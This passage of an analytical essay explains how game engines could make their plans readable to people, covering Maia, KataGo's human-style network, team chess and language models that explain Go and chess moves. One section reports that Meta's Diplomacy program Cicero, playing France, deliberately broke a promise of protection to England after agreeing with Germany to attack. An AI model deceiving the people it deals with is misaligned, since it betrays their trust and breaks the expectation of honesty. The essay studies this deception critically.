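Pressing is the more natural move for a player with Black's aim, but White can learn almost nothing from it. The less common extension reveals Black's aim.

People watching a robot usually want it to succeed, whereas a Go opponent who recognises an aim will try to prevent it. Revealing an aim is less risky for an engine than for a person, because the engine's search already accounts for the opponent's best reply. The engine loses points when it plays the extension even though pressing is worth more. If legible moves were 0.3 points worse on average, playing ten of them would lose 3 points. KataGo gained at least 7 points on Shin Jin-seo in each of their three games, so an engine of that strength could probably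 give up 3 points to be understood and still win an even game against him.

### Engines that imitate people

The best-developed way to make an engine's moves more familiar to people is to train it on human games. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere did this with Maia, a chess network that imitates players of a chosen strength. The project's site, Maia Chess, describes nine versions, each trained on 12 million games by players in a different rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1999. The usual measure is move-matching, the share of positions in which the network's top choice is the move the person played. According to *Introducing Maia*, on the same site, the highest score was just over 52 per cent, and each version was most accurate at predicting players near its own level.

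In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced the third generation, Maia-3, and compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from online blitz games. They left out the first ten moves, which a network can memorise, and moves made in time trouble.

| Program | Input includes earlier moves or positions | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | No | 51.6% |
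| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | Yes | 57.1% |

Stronger players are easier to predict, up to a rating of about 2800. In *Matilda* (2026), a separate test on slower games, the largest Maia-3 model matched 52.1 per cent of moves by players rated 900 to 1200, 61.2 per cent by those rated 2500 to 2800, and 58.0 per cent by those rated above 2800.

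The middle column of the table is relevant to plans. In chess, the best move depends almost entirely on the current position, so earlier positions should help predict a player's move only if people carry something from one move to the next. Monroe and colleagues included earlier positions partly because "players form plans", and their network's predictions improved substantially when it received the last seven positions. *Otter* (2026) reports a similar gain in another human-style chess model, from 47.6 per cent with the position alone to 55.2 per cent for the full model, which also uses the game's history and the players' time.

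Maia-3 did not improve significantly when Monroe and colleagues extended its history from seven positions to 31. If the benefit of history came from plans that last a dozen moves, a longer record might have helped more. Seven positions may be enough to reveal a plan, or they may only show where a player's attention is, since people tend to reply near the last move.

A person who reads a plan into Maia's moves will often predict its next move correctly, even if the network has no such plan, because it learned from people who had such plans. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind people's moves.

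The difference could show over several turns. Suppose 60 per cent of players in some position attack on the left, 40 per cent attack on the right, and all of them keep to their choice for four turns. A network that picks at random in these proportions each turn, with no regard to its earlier moves, would stay on one side for all four turns only 16 per cent of the time:

0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.16

A real network would do better, since its first attacking move changes the position and makes a second one on the same side more likely. Still, it could match single moves very well without following a consistent plan over a game. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly concludes that move-matching is a limited guide to style. In that study, training Maia-2 further on particular players' games raised its average accuracy by only 0.5 per cent. A better test for plans would compare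 stretches of ten moves and check how often the network finishes what it appears to have started.

An engine that imitates people loses nearly all of its superhuman strength, because it also copies their mistakes. Search can restore some of it. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) gave their chess engine Allie a search that varies with the position and tested it online against players rated from 1000 to 2600. Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by 49 Elo points on average, a gap at which the stronger side would score about 57 per cent. Allie also learned how long people think and when they resign.

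Go has had a public equivalent since KataGo 1.15. According to the announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, the new network predicts the moves of players of a chosen rank, or of professionals in a chosen year as far back as 1800. It normally runs alongside the usual network, according to the release notes, and a user can make the engine play in a human style while remaining strong.

A player can run both networks to look for moves that are good and also easy to follow. The player could take all the moves that KataGo estimates are within half a point of its best, then choose the one that the human-style network rates most likely at the player's own rank. KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests a similar use in teaching, where a program that finds two equally large mistakes can skip the one that even a somewhat stronger player would probably have made.

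Such a choice makes moves more familiar but doesn't necessarily make the engine's plan easier to read. In the example above, it would favour pressing the group from below. Players with either aim often do that, so the move would do little to show which aim the engine has.

### Playing on the same side

Partners have more reason than opponents to make their plans clear. On 26 May 2017, at the event in Wuzhen where AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, two Chinese professionals each teamed up with a copy of AlphaGo. Gu Li's team played Black and Lian Xiao's played White, with the person and the program alternating moves within each team. CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017) reports that the partners could not discuss strategy. After about 30 stones, both professionals paused to think for a long time, puzzled by moves that went against Go tradition. Lian used up his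 hour of thinking time and had to play each later move within a minute.

The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), adapted from a DeepMind report, is more positive. It reports that AlphaGo and its human partners agreed with each other's moves, though they sometimes surprised each other. Both accounts may be right, because a professional can approve of a move after long thought without having expected it. Lian did find a weakness in Black's position on the left, and his team won after 220 moves.

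Near the end of the game, DeepMind's AlphaGo, playing on Gu's side, proposed resigning, and Gu refused. He agreed only when it proposed resigning again some moves later. AlphaGo could signal that it rated the game as lost, but it couldn't explain the plan behind its earlier moves or why Gu should resign.

An ordinary search is badly suited to such a partnership, because it assumes that the engine will choose all the later moves for its side. Unless DeepMind changed this for the occasion, AlphaGo was counting on follow-ups that Gu or Lian might not see. Suppose that an ambitious move gives a 60 per cent chance of winning if the partner finds the right continuation and 35 per cent if not. A simpler move gives 55 and 52 per cent. If p is the probability that the partner finds the continuation, the ambitious move is better only when

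35 + 25p > 52 + 3p

which means that p must be above 77 per cent. A search that assumes a partner as good as itself sets p close to 1 and plays the ambitious move every time.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built chess engines that take the partner into account. Their starting point was that people who copy an engine's move often can't follow it up. They used two forms of team chess, in each of which a strong engine and a weak one play together against another such team:

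- In the tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decides which of the two partners plays it, and they cannot consult.
- In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move.

The weak partner was the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, roughly the bottom fifth of players on the site it learned from. The strong partner on the opposing team was a small version of Leela Chess Zero. Hamade and colleagues tried three designs for their own strong partner. One used Maia's network to guide a tree search. Another looked two half-moves ahead and averaged over who might play them, using a model of each player. The third was Leela's network, trained further in team games.

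All three designs beat the team led by Leela. The two-step engine won 66.5 per cent of the tag-team points, counting a draw as half, and the Maia search won about 60 per cent in hand and brain. But these better partners were much weaker than Leela when playing alone. In ordinary chess against Leela, the two-step engine scored only 14 per cent, equivalent to a deficit of about 315 Elo points, and the Maia search scored 0.5 per cent.

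The losses per move show where the tag-team wins came from. Each figure is the average drop in winning chance, in percentage points, in the two-step engine's games.

| | Team with the two-step engine | Team with Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Strong partner | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Weak partner | 3.37 | 4.21 |

The two-step engine played 0.21 points per move worse than Leela, but its weak partner played 0.84 points better than Leela's identical partner.

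A high score in team chess does not prove that anyone could follow the engine. Hamade and colleagues define an engine's actions as interpretable when a weaker agent can follow them up effectively, and by that definition the two-step engine succeeded. But part of its advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. The engine trained in team games also set such traps, and it gave its own partner no measurable immediate help. In hand and brain, the Maia search even led its partner to slightly worse moves than the partner would have picked alone, and made up for this through the opponents' errors.

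The successful engine looked only two half-moves ahead and chose positions in which its partner was likely to play well next, without needing a plan that the partner could share. A person in the partner's place might see a sensible plan and continue it with good results, even though the engine had only compared the partner's probable next moves.

Hamade and colleagues tested their engines with Maia models, not with people. When they replaced the general Maia with 23 models of individual players, the two-step engine's median score dropped to 53.3 per cent, though it was still clearly ahead with 18 of them. Training for one kind of partner did not carry over to Stockfish, a conventional engine, when it was weakened to about the strength of the weak Maia. So an engine that people can follow may need a fairly good model of those particular people. AlphaGo's partners in Wuzhen were far stronger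 than these models, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment in Go.

### Announcing what comes next

The most direct way to make a plan clear is to state it. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn, then reveal their orders at the same time, and no rule obliges them to keep their promises.

Meta's program Cicero (2022) combined a language model with a planner. The planner chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. Because the planner recomputed the moves as the game and negotiations went on, a message could match Cicero's intended move when it was sent but be false by the time orders were due. An ally would then see a betrayal, much as a Go player does when KataGo abandons an attack, but Cicero had actually announced its plan.

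*AI Deception* (2023) argues that some of Cicero's broken promises were worse than this. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It assured England that it would protect the North Sea, then told Germany that they could attack. The paper calls this premeditated deception and contrasts it with the developers' emphasis on honesty. Recomputing alone doesn't explain this well, because Cicero made its agreement with Germany before it reassured England. Alternatively, the language model may have written a message that didn't match the planner's moves. The messages and orders alone fit both explanations, so telling them apart would require comparing each message with the moves the planner had stored when Cicero sent it.

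Building engines for people to follow reduced their playing strength little or not at all. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most of its games of Diplomacy, but finds that it has not mastered communication or persuasion. The paper lists keeping messages consistent with actions as one of the abilities of a true master of the game. A program can therefore win a negotiation game even if its messages don't reliably predict its moves.

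*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general language models with no special training for Diplomacy. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. OpenAI's o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Moonshot's Kimi-K2, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.79). Without negotiation, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). The researchers suggest that o3 plays more strongly when it has no negotiated obligations. If so, taking agreements seriously weakens its play. But negotiation may instead have narrowed the gap by helping Kimi-K2 more than o3, and the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

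Go would make some of this easier. Both players see the whole board, so announcing an aim reveals no hidden move. An engine could also follow a rule for keeping its aim. For example, it could display "territory at the bottom", drop this aim only when another move is worth at least half a point more, and announce the change. By its own estimates, keeping to the aim would lose it less than half a point on any turn. If Morse is right that KataGo often chooses between moves a fifth of a point apart, keeping to the aim for five turns would typically lose about one point.

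Such an engine would have a commitment in roughly Bratman's sense, since the aim would rule out some slightly better moves. The rule would also ensure that the displayed plan is the one that drives its play. Defining the aims would be the hard part. Somebody would have to decide which moves serve "territory at the bottom", and the example of the distant stone that continued an attack shows how easily a person would get this wrong.

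### Explaining Go moves in words

Language models can now play Go and describe their aims in ordinary Go vocabulary. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) took an early step with a model called Mastermind, which predicted the next board position almost without error. The researchers checked its explanations by measuring how much their wording overlapped with existing explanations, and the probability the model assigned to those existing explanations. This is a weak check of accuracy, since "Black can kill the group" and "Black cannot kill the group" overlap almost completely.

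Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used human judges in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*. Their model, LoGos, reads the moves played so far, writes an analysis of the board and candidate moves, and then names its choice. They first trained it on ten million positions annotated by KataGo, 100,000 human commentaries, and examples of reasoning in mathematics and programming. They then trained it on further positions, rewarding each answer according to how highly KataGo ranked the chosen move, how accurate the stated winning chance was, and whether the format was right.

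LoGos reached a level comparable to professional players, well short of KataGo's superhuman strength. In 88.6 per cent of 1,000 test positions, the larger version chose one of KataGo's candidate moves, compared with 87.8 per cent for KataGo's human-style network at its highest rank. KataGo listed up to ten moves per position, so a match does not mean that LoGos found the best one.

Several top amateurs judged the moves and the explanations separately:

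| Explanation | Move correct | Move incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

The moves were correct in 218 of 226 cases. The judges found the explanation wrong in 37 of those 218 (17 per cent) and too vague to assess in another 60. Ma and colleagues mention misused Go terms, of which there are more than 600, and phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence", which fit many opening moves.

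A person who relied on LoGos's explanation of its plan would thus get a clearly correct account only a little more than half the time, even when the move was good. This is unsurprising, because training gave the full reward to an answer with a good move and an accurate estimate of the winning chance, even if its reason was mistaken.

Even the 121 correct explanations may not be the reasons for the moves. The judges could check whether an explanation fitted the board, but not whether the model would have moved differently without it. Because LoGos writes its analysis before naming a move, the text could influence the choice. A researcher could test this by changing the analysis halfway through, such as by replacing "the group on the right is weak" with "the group on the right is safe", and letting the model continue. If the model names the same move however the analysis changes, the stated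 reason probably did not matter.

QUEEN, a chess model from October 2026, comes closer to combining strength with explanation. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built it by connecting the network of Leela Chess Zero to a small language model. To improve it, they had it explain the positions after three promising moves. Another language model combined these explanations into one explanation of why the best move was better than the others, and QUEEN trained on the result. After seven rounds, its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the grandmaster median of 2730 on the same scale. It remained weaker than the Leela network, and Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words.

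They checked the moves, the variations and the prose in different ways. They counted a move as a serious mistake if it lowered the expected result by at least 10 per cent. In 1,000 ordinary positions, QUEEN's recommended move avoided such a mistake 97.1 per cent of the time, but the whole predicted variation was free of them only 66.6 per cent of the time. In about a third of the positions, a reader who trusted the variation would have expected at least one bad move.

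Bhaskar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to rate the written explanations from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 4.45 for fluency but 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, which includes whether it describes the purpose of moves correctly. GPT-5.6-Sol gave its own explanations the highest mark for concepts, 3.61, so its ratings may be biased. Readers have reason not to take fluency as a sign of chess skill, since an older model that lost all 32 of its test games scored 4.94 for fluency.

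Bhaskar and colleagues also worried that QUEEN might copy the move Leela's network preferred and add a reason afterwards. In a test on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's in 53.8 per cent of them. This is good evidence against simple copying, but QUEEN could still choose its move in some other way and add the reason later. In their published example, the best move appears before any reasons, so the written reasons can't have influenced the choice, though the same considerations may have influenced it inside the network.

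The most important test of an explanation in a discussion on the board is whether it helps the other player anticipate what comes next. Researchers could show three groups of Go players the same engine moves, giving the first group the engine's explanations, the second group explanations taken from other games, and the third group none. They could then ask them all to predict which area the engine will play in over its next five turns. If the genuine explanations improved the predictions, players could use them to respond to the engine's aims.
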